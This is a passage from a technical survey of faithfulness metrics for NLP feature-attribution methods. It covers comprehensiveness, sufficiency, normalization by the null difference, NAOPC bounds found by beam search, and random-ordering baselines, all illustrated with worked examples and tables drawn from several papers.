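S is reversed sufficiency and C is comprehensiveness, with negative falls set to zero in both. S(∅) is the reversed sufficiency of an empty rationale, and C(x) is the comprehensiveness of the whole text used as its own rationale. These formulas are simpler than they look, because 1 − S(∅) and C(x) both equal D. Substituting D gives:

NormComp = comprehensiveness fall / D

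NormSuff = 1 − sufficiency fall / D

For the film review, NormComp is 0.60/0.80 = 0.75 and NormSuff is 1 − 0.10/0.80 = 0.875. Deleting "superb" and "loved" removes 75% of the probability that the text added, and keeping only those words preserves 87.5% of it. Whenever D is positive, an empty rationale scores 0 on both measures and the whole text scores 1. The friendly WikiAttack comment's sufficiency score therefore drops from 0.971 to 0.

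Normalization also puts the two scores on a common scale. Carton and colleagues noticed that raw sufficiency and comprehensiveness occupied separate ranges, although both could in theory range from 0 to 1. A small null difference, D, produces this pattern. If D is 0.20, any rationale that does at least as well as an empty one has a reversed sufficiency of 0.80 or more, while comprehensiveness will rarely exceed 0.20.

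Researchers still publish unnormalized scores. Kamp and colleagues used plain sufficiency in 2025, and they note that it remains unclear what counts as a high or low value in absolute terms. Two of their tasks ask whether a sentence contains a certain kind of phrase or name, and the rationale is that phrase or name. A sentence without one presumably has an empty rationale, as in WikiAttack. Its sufficiency score is then p(x) − p(∅), so part of the dataset average reflects the classifier's default prediction rather than any explanation.

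D is the same at every rationale length, so when a score is averaged over several lengths, dividing by D before or after averaging gives the same result, as long as nothing is clipped at 1. Method A's ERASER averages from the second section, 0.39 and 0.304, become a NormComp of 0.49 and a NormSuff of 0.62. Normalization also mostly fixes the problem with the zero-token term, because an empty rationale then scores 0 for every classifier, and including it only multiplies both five-length averages by 5/6.

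### Dividing by the full-input probability

Another way to rescale the falls is to divide them by p(x), the probability on the full text, which gives relative falls. Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025) did this in *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* when they compared attribution methods on seven language models with 1 to 9 billion parameters. For the film review, comprehensiveness becomes 0.60/0.90 = 0.67, and sufficiency, for which lower is still better, becomes 0.10/0.90 = 0.11.

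This corrects for the ceiling that confidence puts on comprehensiveness, since a relative fall in probability can't exceed 1. It doesn't correct for class bias. Suppose the film-review classifier also reads a negative review. With no text, it gives "negative" a probability of 0.90, so even a very negative review can't add much:

| | Positive review | Negative review |
|---|---|---|
| Probability on the full text | 0.90 | 0.98 |
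| Probability on the empty input | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| Probability without the rationale | 0.30 | 0.92 |
| Probability on the rationale alone | 0.80 | 0.97 |
| Comprehensiveness | 0.60 | 0.06 |
| Comprehensiveness divided by full-text probability | 0.67 | 0.06 |
| NormComp | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Sufficiency | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| Sufficiency divided by full-text probability | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| NormSuff | 0.875 | 0.875 |

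In both reviews, the rationale accounts for three quarters of what the text contributed. The relative fall is about 11 times as large for the positive review, almost the same ratio as in the raw scores. Dividing by p(x) amounts to assuming that the classifier would give the predicted class a probability of zero without any text. If p(∅) is zero, the two methods give the same result.

The relative fall has a practical advantage. In a two-class task, its denominator, p(x), is at least 0.50 for the predicted class, whereas the null difference is often close to zero.

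### What changed in the 2020 results

Carton and colleagues applied the null difference to human rationales on six datasets, mainly with a RoBERTa classifier. The null difference varied considerably between classes in WikiAttack, FEVER and E-SNLI. In E-SNLI, the classifier had learned a strong bias towards "neutral" even though the three classes were equally common, so a dataset's class balance doesn't reliably predict p(∅).

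In WikiAttack, annotators marked about 35% of the tokens in comments with personal attacks and under 5% in other comments. The comments without attacks still had higher raw sufficiency. After normalization, their sufficiency was much lower than that of the comments with attacks, which fits their low comprehensiveness. Carton and colleagues conclude that the rationales for comments without attacks are barely more informative than an empty input.

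In FEVER, rationales are about equally long in both classes, yet deleting them lowered the probability of "refutes" much more than that of "supports". Carton and colleagues considered two explanations. Evidence against a claim might be harder to replace with other evidence in the text, or the classifier might predict "supports" by default. NormComp was about equal for the two classes, which favours the second explanation.

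After normalization, human rationales were still more comprehensive for the negative class in both Movie (the film reviews) and MultiRC, where the negative class means answers labelled false. Carton and colleagues say that model bias can't explain these differences, and attribute them to the way the task's meaning interacts with what the model learned. But model bias may still contribute, because the null difference measures the classifier's bias on an empty input, whereas comprehensiveness depends on its behaviour when most of the text remains. Human rationales cover only 11% of the average film review, so deleting them leaves several hundred words. The classifier could favour one class on these damaged reviews and the other on an empty input.

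Normalization also corrected the tendency of human rationales to have better raw sufficiency with weaker classifiers. The exception was logistic regression on SST, where both normalized scores were very high. Carton and colleagues attribute this to the classifier's low confidence on that dataset, which made the null differences small. For example, if the full text gets 0.60, the empty input 0.52 and the text without its rationale 0.54, then NormComp is 0.06/0.08 = 0.75, the same as for the film review.

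This result isn't clearly wrong. The SST rationales were built to include all the high-sentiment phrases, and little else in the text may affect a logistic regression's prediction. NormComp measures a share of the text's total effect on the prediction, so it can be high even when that total effect is small. Reports of NormComp should therefore include the null difference.

Normalized scores still depend on how the classifier was trained. When Carton and colleagues varied the regularization of the logistic regression, a setting that limits the size of its weights, NormSuff and NormComp rose along with accuracy. Both scores also rose on MultiRC, where the classifier never learned the task. Carton and colleagues recommend normalizing but warn against comparing either score across models without care.

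### Small and negative null differences

Dividing by a small number magnifies small changes. The table shows how much NormComp changes if the probability on the altered text moves by 0.005, which a slightly different way of deleting the words could easily cause:

| Null difference | Change in NormComp |
|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.006 |
| 0.20 | 0.025 |
| 0.05 | 0.10 |
| 0.01 | 0.50 |

Clipping the scores between 0 and 1 prevents extreme values, but it can give a meaningless rationale a respectable score. Suppose the null difference is 0.01 and deleting irrelevant words raises or lowers the probability by a random amount of at most 0.03. Half of these changes are rises, which score 0 on NormComp. A third are falls of more than 0.01, which score 1. The remaining sixth average 0.5, so the overall average is 0.42. If keeping only the irrelevant words causes random changes of the same size, NormSuff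 averages 0.58. Without any clipping of the changes, the average fall would be zero.

A null difference can also be negative before the formula sets it to zero. Suppose the film-review classifier predicts "negative" for a mixed review with a probability of 0.70. Its default for "negative" is 0.90, so the text as a whole made that prediction less likely. This happens for every "negative" prediction with a probability below 0.90, which could be a large part of a dataset.

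Setting D to zero in these cases means dividing by zero, so whoever writes the code has to choose what happens next:

- Leaving these inputs out removes the less confident predictions of the default class, so the average no longer describes the whole dataset.
- Scoring them as 0 counts them as failures of the attribution method, although no other rationale could have scored better.
- Adding a small constant such as 0.01 to the denominator turns a fall of 0.05 into a ratio of 5, which clipping reduces to a perfect 1.

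Keeping the negative value would be worse. Suppose deleting the praise from the mixed review raises the probability of "negative" from 0.70 to 0.85. The fall in probability is −0.15 and the null difference is −0.20, so the ratio is 0.75. The praise, which lowered the probability of the predicted class, would get the same score as "superb" and "loved" did for the positive review.

None of these choices is clearly right, because the text makes no positive contribution to divide up. A results table should at least show how many inputs had a null difference of zero and how they were handled.

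### Scores above 1

Carton and colleagues justify their scale by saying that no rationale should be much less sufficient than an empty one, or much more comprehensive than the whole text. The qualifier "much" is necessary because a rationale can exceed both limits. If a positive review also contains complaints, deleting the praise leaves only the complaints, and the probability of "positive" may drop below its value on the empty input. The fall is then larger than the null difference. In the linear example with features a, b and c, the fall is 0.4 and the null difference is 0.2.

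Clipping hides how far the probability falls below the empty-input prediction. Suppose the full text gets 0.90 and the empty input gets 0.50, so D is 0.40. Removing one method's rationale lowers the probability to 0.45, and removing another's lowers it to 0.10. The ratios are 1.125 and 2, but both methods get a NormComp of 1. Clipping also gives a NormSuff of 0 both to a rationale that does slightly worse than an empty input and to one that does far worse. Carton and colleagues' check on the effect of clipping compared only raw scores, so it doesn't cover clipping at 1.

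Research on circuits shows how large the ratios can get without clipping. A circuit is a part of a model's internal computation that researchers believe is responsible for a particular behaviour. To test one, they switch off everything else and compute:

faithfulness = [m(circuit) − m(∅)] / [m(full model) − m(∅)]

Here m measures the behaviour, and m(∅) is its value with every component switched off. The formula has the same form as NormSuff without clipping. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024), which studies sentences that mislead readers about their grammar, reports a faithfulness of 0.20 for one sentence type's circuit and 3.48 for another's. Clipping would turn the 3.48 into a perfect score, even though that circuit overshoots the full model's behaviour by too much to reproduce it.

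Edin and colleagues describe two measures that average over circuits of different sizes. One averages the faithfulness itself, so values above 1 improve the score. The other averages the distance from 1, so values above 1 make the score worse, and a faithfulness of 3.48 counts as an error of 2.48. Edin and colleagues object to the distance measure because it penalizes a method for correctly finding components that work against the behaviour and including them in the circuit. For text rationales, the choice depends on the rationale's purpose. Overshooting is an error if the rationale is supposed to reproduce the prediction, but if it is supposed to list the words that favour the prediction, overshooting is to be expected when the text also contains evidence against that prediction.

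### Which empty input?

There are several ways to produce an input without content. Carton and colleagues deleted all the words and kept only RoBERTa's markers for the start and end of the text. Chrysostomou and Aletras used a sequence of zeros, as did Zhao and Aletras. Edin and colleagues replaced deleted tokens with the embedding of a space character. Another option is to replace every word with the model's mask token.

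The choice affects both scores, in opposite directions. The following probabilities for the film review are invented, but differences of this kind are plausible because the classifier probably never saw any of these inputs in training:

| Empty input | Probability of "positive" | Null difference | NormComp before clipping | NormSuff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words deleted | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.875 |
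| Words masked | 0.35 | 0.55 | 1.09 | 0.82 |
| Embeddings set to zero | 0.50 | 0.40 | 1.50 | 0.75 |

A smaller null difference makes the same fall in the prediction look larger, which makes the comprehensiveness score look better and the sufficiency score look worse. A reader who knows only that a paper normalized its scores can't tell which of these rows applies.

Deleting all the words from a single text always leaves the same empty input, so a classifier has one default probability per class. Masking or zeroing keeps the original number of positions, so the default can change with the length of the text. The evaluator should use the same procedure for the empty input as for the rationales. If the test masks the rationale but computes the null difference from a sequence of zeros, a rationale that covers the whole text may not score 1.

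For tasks with two inputs, an evaluator must also decide what the empty input leaves out. In FEVER, the classifier reads a passage and a claim. Carton and colleagues join the two into one text and count the claim as part of the rationale, so their empty input contains neither. An evaluator could instead keep the claim and delete only the passage. The null difference would then measure what the passage adds to a prediction made from the claim alone. This seems closer to what a fact-checker wants to know, and the difference would be smaller if the classifier could guess the label from the claim's wording.

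More basically, an empty input may not show a classifier's bias at all, since the output might just be a reaction to strange input. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, discuss the same issue for circuits, noting that zero is an arbitrary value for a model's internal activations and can push the model far from its usual conditions. They prefer to insert activations from other inputs, or an average over many inputs, which removes the information that varies between inputs and keeps what they have in common. For text, the equivalent would be to average the classifier's predictions over unrelated texts from the same dataset. That would probably give a more realistic default, but it would also depend on the mixture of classes in those texts.

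### Formulas in later papers

Chrysostomou and Aletras and Zhao and Aletras divide both scores by 1 − S(∅), which is the null difference, so their formulas agree with Carton's. Ferreira and colleagues give the same null difference and NormComp, but their printed formula for NormSuff has a different denominator:

[S(r) − S(∅)] / [1 − S(r)]

The denominator uses the prediction on the rationale where Carton's uses the prediction on the empty input, so it equals the sufficiency fall and the formula simplifies to D/fall − 1. For the film review, this gives 0.80/0.10 − 1 = 7 instead of 0.875. If a rationale preserves the prediction perfectly, its fall is zero and its score is undefined. With clipping at 1, every rationale that has a nonzero fall and preserves at least half of the text's contribution would get the same top score.

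This is probably a misprint that didn't affect the results, because Ferreira and colleagues plot NormSuff for rationales containing 100% of the tokens, where the printed formula would divide by zero. But anyone who implements the metric from that paper will get very different numbers.

Zhao and Shan (2024), in *ReAGent*, adapted the normalized scores to models that generate text. Such a model chooses its next token from a vocabulary of many thousands, and they found the probability of any single token too sensitive to be useful. They replaced the fall in probability with the Hellinger distance, which compares two whole probability distributions:

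H = √[½ Σ (√pᵢ − √qᵢ)²]

pᵢ and qᵢ are the probabilities of token i before and after the change. The distance is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that share no possible outcomes. Zhao and Shan divide each distance by the distance between the outputs for the full input and for a zero input. A distance can't be negative, so the problem of negative null differences disappears. However, a distance also doesn't show whether the model became more or less confident in its original choice. They set negative sufficiency scores to zero, but their formula for comprehensiveness has no upper limit.

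Applied to the two-word rationale from the film review, with 0.10 as the probability for every version of the empty input, the formulas give:

| Source | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Carton and colleagues | 0.75 | 0.875 |
| Chrysostomou and Aletras | 0.75 | 0.875 |
| Zhao and Aletras | 0.75 | 0.875 |
| Ferreira and colleagues, as printed | 0.75 | 7 |
| Zhao and Shan | 0.73 | 0.84 |
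| Edin and colleagues (2025) | 0.67 | 0.11, lower is better |

### Averaging over inputs

For a single input, normalization can't reverse the ranking of attribution methods. All methods share the same null difference, so NormComp divides every comprehensiveness fall by the same positive number. NormSuff divides the sufficiency falls by that number too, then subtracts the result from 1. The ranking can change only if clipping turns a difference into a tie.

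Ties also lower diagnosticity, the share of comparisons in which a method's explanation scores better than a random one. If the method's rationale and the random one both raise the predicted probability, setting negative drops to zero gives both a NormSuff of 1, so the method doesn't get a win. This may explain part of the low diagnosticity that Zhao and Aletras measured.

Averaging over a dataset is different, because each input has its own null difference. Chrysostomou and Aletras report the mean of the normalized scores, which for NormComp is:

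mean of ratios = (1/n) Σ (fallᵢ / Dᵢ)

Each fall in probability is weighted by 1/Dᵢ, where Dᵢ is the input's null difference. A fall of 0.01 on an input with a null difference of 0.04 raises the average as much as a fall of 0.20 on an input with a null difference of 0.80. A method that does well on inputs where removing all the text barely changes the prediction can therefore score higher than one with a larger average fall before normalization.

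The alternative is to average the falls and the null differences separately, and then divide:

ratio of means = Σ fallᵢ / Σ Dᵢ

The two can differ widely. Suppose a dataset of 100 comments resembles WikiAttack, with a classifier that predicts "no attack" by default:

| | 90 comments without attacks | 10 comments with attacks | All 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average null difference | 0.03 | 0.90 | 0.117 |
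| Average fall | 0.006 | 0.72 | 0.077 |
| Normalized score | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.26 or 0.66 |

Assuming that all comments in a group are alike, the mean of ratios is 0.26, because nine tenths of the comments score 0.20. The ratio of means is 0.66, because the ten attacks supply most of the total null difference. The mean of ratios describes the typical comment, while the ratio of means is the share of the text's total effect that the rationales account for.

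Miller and colleagues found this kind of discrepancy in real circuits. They studied a circuit in GPT-2 that completes sentences about two people with the right name, and measured how much of the full model's preference for that name the circuit recovers. Their percentage divides by the full model's preference without subtracting an empty baseline, but this denominator can also be close to zero. Scores on individual inputs reached tens of thousands of percent, and averaging before dividing gave a lower overall score than dividing before averaging.

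The ratio of means is more stable than the mean of ratios, and it can include inputs with a null difference of zero. But it is less useful for choosing an attribution method, because the total null difference on a given classifier and dataset is the same for every method. The ratio of means therefore always ranks methods in the same order as the unnormalized average, and can only change comparisons between classifiers, datasets or classes. The mean of ratios can change the order of methods, but it does so by giving more weight to the inputs with the least reliable denominators.

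## What do random, best and worst token orderings add as reference points?

The null difference measures how much a whole text contributes to a prediction, but not how well an attribution method ranked its tokens. A comprehensiveness of 0.20 might be close to the highest score any ranking could reach on that text, or no better than deleting tokens at random. To find out, researchers can use the same classifier to score random orderings of the tokens, as well as the best and worst orderings a search can find.

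### Random orderings

DeYoung and colleagues included a random baseline for every dataset in ERASER. They gave each token a random importance score, computed comprehensiveness and sufficiency on the usual grid of lengths, and averaged the results of 10 runs:

| Dataset | Comp., attention | Comp., LIME | Comp., random | Suff., attention | Suff., LIME | Suff., random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
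| Evidence Inference | −0.002 | 0.006 | −0.001 | −0.023 | −0.128 | −0.026 |
| BoolQ | 0.010 | 0.028 | 0.000 | 0.022 | −0.154 | 0.005 |
| Film reviews | 0.129 | 0.187 | 0.058 | 0.097 | 0.093 | 0.330 |
| FEVER | 0.037 | 0.212 | 0.034 | 0.122 | 0.014 | 0.122 |
| MultiRC | 0.036 | 0.213 | 0.029 | 0.052 | −0.079 | 0.081 |
| CoS-E | 0.080 | 0.223 | 0.072 | 0.217 | 0.143 | 0.224 |
| e-SNLI | 0.105 | 0.437 | 0.081 | 0.583 | 0.389 | 0.487 |

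On film reviews, attention's sufficiency of 0.097 is much better than the random 0.330. On e-SNLI, its 0.583 is worse than the random 0.487, so the words with the most attention preserved the prediction less well than random words did. Attention beats random on sufficiency for only three of the seven datasets. It beats random on comprehensiveness for six, but by at most 0.024 on all of them except film reviews. LIME beats random on both scores for every dataset.

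The random rows also provide information about the classifiers. On Evidence Inference and BoolQ, where the classifiers had F1 scores below 0.5, random comprehensiveness and sufficiency are both close to zero. DeYoung and colleagues conclude that classifiers that do badly on their task tend to have poor token orderings, with only marginal differences between methods. Attention's scores fit that conclusion, but LIME's negative sufficiency on BoolQ means it found words that raise the predicted probability considerably.

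On most datasets, random orderings do much worse on sufficiency than on comprehensiveness, partly because the grid is weighted toward short rationales, which raise the sufficiency score and lower comprehensiveness. If the average covers every length from no tokens to all of them, a random ordering has the same expected score on both metrics, because the tokens left after a random selection are also a random selection. Comprehensiveness minus sufficiency is then about zero for any classifier. *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics* (Zhou and Shah, 2022) used such an average for a RoBERTa classifier on SST, and random orderings scored 0.218 on comprehensiveness and 0.212 on sufficiency.

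*Stability Bands for Feature Attribution* (2026) compares attribution methods on models of tabular data and includes the average score of 20 random deletion orders as a baseline. On a retail dataset, three methods had AOPC scores of 0.380, 0.390 and 0.412, compared with 0.325 for random orders. Most of each score therefore comes from deleting features, regardless of the order.

Beating a random ordering shows that a ranking contains some information about the classifier, but not how much information the ranking misses. The retail score of 0.412 could be close to the best achievable score or far below it.

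### Perfect explanations with different scores

In *Normalized AOPC*, Edin and colleagues show that two perfectly explained models can get different scores. They use two linear models with four features, each equal to 1 if it is present and 0 if it isn't:

f₁ = 0.2x₁ + 0.3x₂ + 0.1x₃ + 0.4x₄

f₂ = 0.0x₁ + 0.1x₂ + 0.7x₃ + 0.2x₄

With all the features present, both models output 1.0. The correct attribution for each feature is its coefficient, so there is no doubt about the right ranking. Comprehensiveness deletes the most important features first and averages the falls, while sufficiency, in the version that Edin and colleagues use, deletes the least important first:

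| Model and order | 1 deleted | 2 deleted | 3 deleted | 4 deleted | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| f₁, most important first | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.75 (comprehensiveness) |
| f₂, most important first | 0.7 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.90 (comprehensiveness) |
| f₁, least important first | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.50 (sufficiency) |
| f₂, least important first | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 0.35 (sufficiency) |

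Both explanations are perfect, but both scores are better for f₂ because it gets most of its output from one feature, while f₁ spreads its output over several. Edin and colleagues accept that relying on few features may be desirable in a model, but argue that researchers should measure it separately, for example with entropy.

A random baseline wouldn't reveal this problem. Deleting features in random order lowers either model's output by 0.25 per feature on average, so the random score is 0.625 for both. The null difference wouldn't reveal it either, since it is 1.0 for both models.

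### Features that work together

The other two models in the paper combine features with logical operations:

f₃ = 0.7(x₁ ∨ x₂) + 0.3(x₃ ∨ x₄)

f₄ = 0.7(x₁ ∧ x₂) + 0.3(x₃ ∧ x₄)

OR (∨) gives 1 if at least one of its two features is present, and AND (∧) gives 1 only if both are. In text, OR is like a review with two synonyms for "excellent", where either word is enough, and AND is like two words that matter only in combination.

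In the OR model, deleting only one feature of a pair doesn't change the output. The fastest way to lower the output is to delete x₁ and x₂, then x₃ and x₄. The cumulative falls after each deletion are 0, 0.7, 0.7 and 1.0, which average 0.60. The slowest way is to delete one feature from each pair, then the other feature of the weaker pair, and finally the remaining feature. The cumulative falls are then 0, 0, 0.3 and 1.0, which average 0.325.

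In the AND model, deleting one feature of a pair eliminates the pair's whole effect. The fastest order starts with one feature from each pair and averages 0.925. The slowest order deletes both features of the weaker pair before either feature of the stronger pair and averages 0.65. The AND model's lowest possible score is higher than the OR model's highest.

The following table includes the average for random orderings, which follows from the same formulas:

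| Model | Worst comprehensiveness | Random | Best comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| f₁ (linear, spread out) | 0.50 | 0.625 | 0.75 |
| f₂ (linear, concentrated) | 0.35 | 0.625 | 0.90 |
| f₃ (OR) | 0.325 | 0.417 | 0.60 |
| f₄ (AND) | 0.65 | 0.833 | 0.925 |

Sufficiency here is the same average with the order reversed, so the lowest value in each row is also the best possible sufficiency. But one ranking can't always achieve both the best comprehensiveness and the best sufficiency. In the OR model, the ranking x₂, x₄, x₃, x₁ has a sufficiency of 0.325, the best possible, and a comprehensiveness of 0.325, the worst possible. Keeping only the top two features preserves the whole output, and so does deleting them, because each pair still has a member in both cases.

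### Rescaling between the limits

Edin and colleagues propose to rescale each score by its limits, which they call Normalized AOPC, or NAOPC:

NAOPC = (AOPC − lower limit) / (upper limit − lower limit)

The limits are the lowest and highest AOPC that any token ordering could reach for that classifier and text. After normalization with these limits, perfect comprehensiveness is 1 and perfect sufficiency is 0, so the correct explanations of f₁ and f₂ now get equal scores.

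The formula above follows the paper's pseudocode. Edin and colleagues print a different equation in both the preprint and the version published in 2025, which subtracts the upper limit in the numerator instead. That lowers every score by 1, so the best comprehensiveness would be 0 and the worst −1, but rankings wouldn't change. The printed equation is evidently a misprint, since the normalized scores they report are positive.

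Like NormComp, NAOPC can't change the ranking of attribution methods on a single text, because it shifts and rescales all their scores by the same amounts. Shanklin and colleagues use this property to decide when two ways of writing a faithfulness criterion are equivalent. A one-token text has no NAOPC score, because it has only one ordering, which makes the denominator zero.

#### Random isn't always in the middle

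NAOPC gives every model the same endpoints, but the score for a random ordering still depends on the model. It is 0.50 for both linear models, 0.33 for the OR model and 0.67 for the AND model. A normalized comprehensiveness of 0.60 is therefore clearly better than random for the OR model but worse than random for the AND model.

Shapley values, which SHAP estimates, provide a more realistic example. Here x₁ and x₂ get 0.35 each, and x₃ and x₄ get 0.15 each. These values are the same for the OR and AND models, and so is the ranking:

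| Ranking x₁, x₂, x₃, x₄ | OR model | AND model |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | 0.60 | 0.85 |
| Normalized comprehensiveness | 1.00 | 0.73 |
| Normalized comprehensiveness of random orderings | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| Normalized sufficiency (lower is better) | 0.27 | 0.00 |

So the normalized scores still depend on how the model combines its features. The AND model's 0.73 is also weaker than it looks, because it is only 18% of the way from the random ordering's score to the best ordering's.

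Another option is to make random ordering the zero point. *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP* (2021) introduced such a score, RACU ("relative area between curves"). To compute it, one masks tokens in order of importance, plots the model's performance, and measures the area between that curve and the curve for random masking. The area is negative wherever the method does worse than random, and the total is divided by the area for a theoretical optimum. Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2023) also use RACU in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*. A RACU of zero always means "no better than random", whereas an NAOPC score can be compared with random only if the score for random ordering is reported too.

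### How to find the limits

The exact version of NAOPC tries every ordering of the tokens. A text of N tokens has N! orderings, which is 120 for five tokens and about 479 million for 12. Edin and colleagues therefore used the exact version only on texts of up to 12 tokens.

They give N! as the number of times the classifier has to run, but an efficient program would need far fewer. The classifier's output depends only on which tokens are missing, not on the order in which they were removed. Twelve tokens have only 4,096 possible subsets, so a program could store one output for each and use those to find the best ordering. Twenty tokens would require about a million runs, which is a lot of computation but possible. Even this approach is infeasible for a film review of 132 words.

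For longer texts, they use beam search, which keeps only the most promising partial orderings:

1. Delete each token on its own and record the fall.
2. Keep the B tokens with the largest falls, where B is the beam size.
3. Extend each of these partial orderings by every remaining token, and add the new fall to its running total.
4. Keep the B orderings with the highest totals, and repeat until no tokens remain.
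5. Divide the best total by N to get the upper limit.

A second search keeps the lowest totals to find the lower limit. Together, the two searches need about B × N² runs of the classifier, compared with N for an ordinary AOPC. With a beam size of 5 and BERT running on an A100 GPU, a text of 100 tokens took about a minute and a text of 512 tokens took about 10 minutes. The limits don't depend on the attribution method, so researchers can reuse them for every method they test on the same classifier and dataset.

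A beam of 5 was enough for most of the datasets, but AG News needed a beam of 1,000. At that size, its median text of 37 words requires about 1.37 million runs, slightly more than a 512-token text requires with a beam of 5. Edin and colleagues suspect that the AG News classifiers react only when several words are removed together, but they haven't tested this.

The OR model shows how that could happen. Deleting any one token leaves its output unchanged, so x₁ and x₃ tie as the first deletion in a search with a beam of 1. If the search starts with x₃, it then deletes x₄ for an immediate fall of 0.3 and ends with an average of 0.40, missing the true upper limit of 0.60. A beam of 2 can make the same mistake by keeping x₃ and x₄, but a beam of 3 avoids it because it has to keep x₁ or x₂.

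If the search misses the real limits, the estimated range is too narrow. With an upper limit of 0.40 instead of 0.60, the Shapley ranking of the OR model would have a normalized comprehensiveness of 3.67. A score above 1 reveals the mistake, but a smaller error could go unnoticed and make a mediocre method look good. To choose the beam size, Edin and colleagues start at 1 and keep doubling it until the limits stay nearly constant for two doublings in a row. This is a sensible check, but an even larger beam could still find wider limits.

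### What changed in the experiments

Edin and colleagues tested twelve classifiers, all versions of BERT, DistilBERT, RoBERTa or GPT-2 with at most 124 million parameters. The five datasets were IMDB, SST2, AG News, SNLI and Yelp, which contains reviews labelled by sentiment. They compared eight attribution methods, including attention, LIME, Integrated Gradients and DecompX, which traces information through all the layers of a transformer.

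On 339 short Yelp reviews with a median length of five words, an exhaustive search found an average upper limit on AOPC of about 0.3 for a RoBERTa classifier trained on IMDB and about 0.8 for a BERT classifier trained on Yelp. An AOPC of 0.25 would therefore be close to the maximum for the RoBERTa classifier but poor for the BERT classifier. The classifiers differ in both architecture and training data, so the comparison doesn't show which of these differences caused the gap.

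They then measured how much normalization changed the rankings, using Kendall's rank correlation. It is 1 if two rankings are identical and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. They calculated it separately for rankings of classifiers and rankings of attribution methods:

| Dataset | Classifiers, comp. | Classifiers, suff. | Methods, comp. | Methods, suff. |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 0.87 | 0.47 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
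| SST2 | 0.89 | 0.43 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| IMDB | 0.93 | 0.72 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| SNLI | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.86 |
| AG News | 0.25 | 0.67 | 0.90 | 0.83 |

Without ties, a correlation of 0.25 means that 37.5% of pairs switched places, and 0.81 means that about 10% did. Normalization usually changed the order of classifiers more than the order of methods. Edin and colleagues say that this pattern holds on every dataset, but for sufficiency on SNLI, the classifiers kept their order and some of the methods didn't. The values for AG News and SNLI are also rough because each dataset had only three classifiers, so one swap of neighbours lowers the correlation from 1 to 0.33.

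In their limitations section, Edin and colleagues write that normalization did not alter the ranking of attribution methods within a model. This is too strong, because all of the method correlations are below 1. As with NormComp, the changes in ranking must come from averaging over texts. Suppose one text has limits of 0.10 and 0.90, and another has limits of 0.10 and 0.20. Method P scores 0.70 and 0.12 on them, and method Q scores 0.62 and 0.18. P has the higher raw average, 0.41 to 0.40, but after normalization Q leads by 0.725 to 0.475. Normalization gives both texts equal weight, although the order of deletion barely affects the score on the second.

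Their advice is still reasonable. They recommend normalizing when comparing classifiers or judging a score on its own, but consider it unnecessary when ranking methods on one classifier and dataset. They also say their experiments covered too few models and tasks to rule out exceptions.

Large differences between classifiers remained after normalization. On longer Yelp reviews, DecompX had a normalized comprehensiveness of 0.75 for the BERT classifier and 0.44 for the RoBERTa classifier, both trained on IMDB. Edin and colleagues suggest that most attribution methods treat features as independent, which may work poorly for this RoBERTa classifier. Another possible reason, based on the toy models, is that random orderings have different normalized scores for the two classifiers. Normalizing the random scores as well would help distinguish these explanations.

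### Dilution in long texts

Normalization changed the results less on long texts than on short ones. Edin and colleagues suggest that a classifier uses only a few words of a long text, so most deletions have no effect. An average over every possible rationale length then consists mainly of steps that change nothing. With a good ranking, comprehensiveness approaches its maximum and sufficiency approaches zero, regardless of the details.

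Consider a text with four decisive words, each of which adds 0.20 to the predicted probability, while the remaining words do nothing. The null difference is 0.80. The table compares the best and worst orderings with a method that ranks ten irrelevant words ahead of the four decisive ones:

| Length of text | Worst AOPC | Best AOPC | AOPC with ten irrelevant words first | NAOPC with ten irrelevant words first |
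|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 words | 0.10 | 0.74 | 0.34 | 0.38 |
| 200 words | 0.01 | 0.794 | 0.754 | 0.95 |

In the long text, the lower limit is close to 0 and the upper limit is close to the null difference, so NAOPC gives almost the same result as dividing by the null difference. The search for limits is therefore less useful for long texts, where it takes the most computation.

NAOPC doesn't correct for dilution either. The method in the last two columns puts nothing useful in its top ten words, so its comprehensiveness at ten words alone is zero, but it still scores 0.95 on the long text. Edin and colleagues suggest that counting only the tokens that affect the decision would make normalization affect short and long texts similarly, but they don't offer a way to identify those tokens.

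### Is the best ordering a good standard?

The upper limit in NAOPC comes from a search for the token ordering with the highest score. A method can therefore be marked down for not matching an ordering that scores well but explains the classifier badly. Zhou and Shah, whose beam search inspired the one in NAOPC, raised the possibility that if comprehensiveness and sufficiency measure the quality of an explanation, researchers could stop using methods such as LIME and search directly for the explanation with the best scores.

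They tried this on SST with a beam of 100, looking for the ordering with the largest difference between comprehensiveness and sufficiency:

| Explanation | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency | Share of the distance from random to searched comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searched ordering | 0.740 | 0.020 | 100% |
| LIME | 0.682 | 0.033 | 89% |
| SHAP | 0.612 | 0.034 | 75% |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.525 | 0.044 | 59% |
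| Simple gradient | 0.327 | 0.108 | 21% |
| Random | 0.218 | 0.212 | 0% |

The last column combines two reference points and shows that LIME was close to the best ordering the search found, while the simple gradient was much closer to random. Even a beam of 1 reached a comprehensiveness of 0.717, and it took 0.38 seconds per explanation, compared with 4.75 seconds for LIME.

Zhou and Shah acknowledge an objection based on Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good one once people optimize for it. Their search might find orderings that exploit the classifier's odd reactions to a few damaged texts. To test this, they added random noise to the rankings. The searched ordering lost comprehensiveness slightly faster than the others but stayed ahead, even when the noise moved many words. Deleting words in the searched order also changed the classifier's decision with the smallest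 share of words removed, 25.2% compared with 28.1% for LIME. These tests still rely on deleting words, so an ordering that benefits from strange inputs could do well on all of them.

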